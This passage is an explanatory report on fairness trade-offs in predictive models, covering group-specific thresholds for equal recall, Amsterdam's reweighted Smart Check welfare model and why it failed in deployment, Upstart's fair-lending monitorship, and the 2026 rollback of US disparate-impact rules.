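Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who turn out to have the predicted outcome. Their fairness criterion was equal recall, also called equal true-positive rates. Equal recall differs from neutrality because it allows groups to have different acceptance rates. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with 200 people in need in one and 100 in the other. A list that reaches 30% of the people in need in each group, with 60% precision in both, contains 100 people from the first group and 50 from the second. Recall is equal, but the acceptance rates are 10% and 5%.

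The method uses group-specific thresholds. For each person in a past cohort, it calculates what share of their group's positive cases score at least as high. It then ranks the whole cohort by that share, lowest first, and fills the list from the top. Each group keeps the number of places it got for the next cohort's list, and those places go to the group's highest scorers.

Without the adjustment, recall was 50% higher for white people than for others in the mental health programme, and the disparity was as large as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings, which is fewer than five people on a list of 500. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence by itself because each test used only five to ten cohorts. The small size of the changes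 is more persuasive.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited capacity keeps the loss of precision small. With few places, the cut-off is high, and people just above and just below it are often true positives. Moving a few places between groups therefore changes their recall a lot but loses little precision, because the people who gain and lose places have similar chances of being positive. If 50 of the 500 places moved to people who were on average 10 percentage points less likely to be positive, the list would contain five fewer positive cases and precision would fall by one percentage point. A programme with many places would have a lower cut-off, where positive cases are rarer, and might need to move many more places.

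This explanation is plausible but untested. When Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the mental health list, the adjustment made essentially no difference to precision at any length they tried. They expect a larger loss where the features predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

Constraining training can also fail when a programme needs a list of fixed length. In the mental health data, one such method was meant to produce scores with equal false-negative rates, and therefore equal recall, across groups. But for the 500 highest scores, recall was no more equal than with an ordinary model, because the constraint did not apply at the cut-off the programme needed.

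Another variant chose the best model for each group separately. It was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, probably because sampling error often determines which model looks best for a small group. The chosen model's estimated precision was then too high, so the method reserved too few places for that group.

In these tests on historical records, Rodolfa and colleagues set the thresholds on one cohort and checked them on a later one. A random split of the Adult dataset, by contrast, tests a model on people from the same period as its training data.

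### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had less success when it deployed a corrected model. The city wanted a model that would identify welfare applications needing investigation, reduce the total number of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model, Smart Check, learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application. An employee then checked the applications it flagged.

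Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in 2025. The Pulitzer Center says that the city disclosed several versions of the algorithm and data on real applicants. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

None of the 15 features stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. The original model nevertheless treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants very differently:

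| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The parity gap was 18.5 points, to the disadvantage of non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share (the second row) to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. In the existing caseworker process, non-Dutch applicants appeared less likely than Dutch applicants to face a needless investigation.

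Smart Check was also a weak model. It classified 58% of the non-Dutch applicants in this sample and 60% of the Dutch ones correctly. The published rates imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation-worthy", so flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been slightly more accurate for that group. Even a model that predicted every label correctly would have had a parity gap of 13 points. The labels were themselves doubtful, as the city admitted that caseworkers interpreted them subjectively.

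To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, much as Kamiran and Calders had done by sex. After the reweighting, people with Western and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share on past applications. Lighthouse Reports does not separately report how much accuracy was lost through reweighting.

The gap in the last row of the table widened, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants on the third row's measure. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect model can't satisfy all these criteria at once, but it can improve on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such conflicts as mathematically guaranteed. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow the gaps in the first three rows. It would tend to widen the gap in the fourth, because the non-Dutch applicants still flagged would be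 the clearest cases, and flags on non-Dutch applicants were already wrong less often than flags on Dutch applicants.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

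The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If 7% was the true rate and half the training cases had that label, the model's cut-off score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off would have fixed this.

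The reversed bias is harder to explain. Selection bias may be one cause, because the training data covered only people the city had already investigated, and weights fitted to those records may not suit all applicants. Sampling error may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. The reweighted model would have passed a benchmark test, because its bias appeared only when it was applied to new applicants.

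### The search for a less discriminatory loan model

The most detailed public account of a real lender's trade-off concerns Upstart, an American platform whose model helps banks and investors decide on consumer loans. The model considers applicants' education, and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared that this disadvantaged people of colour. Under an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the law firm Relman Colfax was appointed as independent monitor to test whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict as well.

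Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) measures approvals by the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's acceptance rate divided by another's. For the ten loan applicants, the ratio is 40%/80%, or 0.5. The monitor searched for alternative models if a group's ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. Both conditions held for Black applicants compared with white applicants. This is the only one of the three cases whose main measure compares acceptance rates, though the monitor had only estimates of applicants' race.

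The search retrained the model with many subsets of its input variables and many training settings, and compared the resulting accuracy and approval ratios. It used race only to compare the finished models, so none of them used race as an input when making decisions.

The monitor then had to decide how much accuracy a lender could be expected to give up. Upstart's main measure, which the public reports call the Error Metric, combines errors in predicting default and early repayment. The monitor averaged the existing model's error over five test portions of the data and found that this average had a standard error of 10 points. An alternative was acceptable if its average error was at most 10 points higher, because Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it deployed the existing model.

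Two candidates illustrate the choice:

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric (points) | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Loan funders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Loan funders' annual rate of return (percentage points) | −0.45 | −1.27 |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor favoured Model 2 because Model 4's error exceeded the limit. The public report omits the exact ratios, so nobody outside the monitorship can plot the models' trade-offs.

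The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which makes any model whose predictions differ look worse. On past borrowers, Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did.

In a separate experiment, the monitor trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018. Compared with the other model, the less discriminatory one had an error 8.9 points higher on further loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. It did better on two of the five portions of the later data. A loss of accuracy measured during development may therefore largely disappear in use. This evidence is limited because the monitor had used data up to 2021, including the test loans, to choose which variables to drop.

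Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so nobody used Model 2. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but rejected the monitor's rule for acceptable accuracy loss. The monitor checks whether the alternative model's error falls within the likely range of the existing model's error. Upstart instead compares the two models on the same portions of test data and checks whether they differ by a statistically significant amount.

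Upstart's comparison is statistically sounder because two models tested on the same borrowers share much of their sampling error. A difference of 4.8 points can therefore be real even if each model's own error is uncertain by 10. A standard error is also a poor measure of how much accuracy a business can accept losing, because the monitor's range depends on how much testing the lender does. With the 15 test portions that Upstart normally uses, the limit would be about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just meet it.

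But a statistically significant loss of accuracy can still be too small to matter, and the monitor warns that a lender will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it must be as accurate as the existing one. The existing model is optimised for the measure used in the comparison, so most alternatives will score slightly worse. Some other lenders accept a fixed loss, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure. Upstart's practice suggests a stricter limit. It typically requires an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model, so a loss of 4.8 points is probably not trivial to it. Upstart argued that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, and a benchmark that showed Model 2's loss of accuracy would not have established whether they would tolerate it.

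Upstart says its stricter test can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The company also set 0.90 as the ratio that triggers a search, but it uses its newest search technique, which is based on adversarial debiasing, mainly for ratios below 0.80.

### US lending law in 2026

Two legal rules shaped the search. A lender could not use a protected attribute, or a close stand-in for one, in its model, with limited exceptions such as favouring elderly applicants. A lender could also be liable for disparate impact if a less discriminatory model would reasonably meet its business needs.

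Only the first rule remains in federal credit regulation. The CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability in November 2025 (CFPB, 2025), and its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has an effective date of July 21, 2026. Lenders therefore no longer have a reason under the regulation to search for a model like Model 2.

The rule also narrows the exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. According to the CFPB's summary, the new rule forbids using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) specifies that the ban applies to for-profit lenders. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship, which would have used applicants' census tracts to target lower interest rates, but the advocacy groups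 and the monitor decided they could not collaborate on it or endorse it.

Enforcement has also weakened at the Federal Trade Commission, which has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's August 2026 article *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The new rule covers only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it does not settle the matter for every loan. The Fair Housing Act, a separate law, also prohibits disparate impact, according to Relman Colfax (2024). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to block the new rule on October 29, 2026. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

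*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. If courts accept a broad version of that argument, the legal risk would extend beyond group-specific thresholds to choosing one attribute-blind model over another because it approves more Black applicants.
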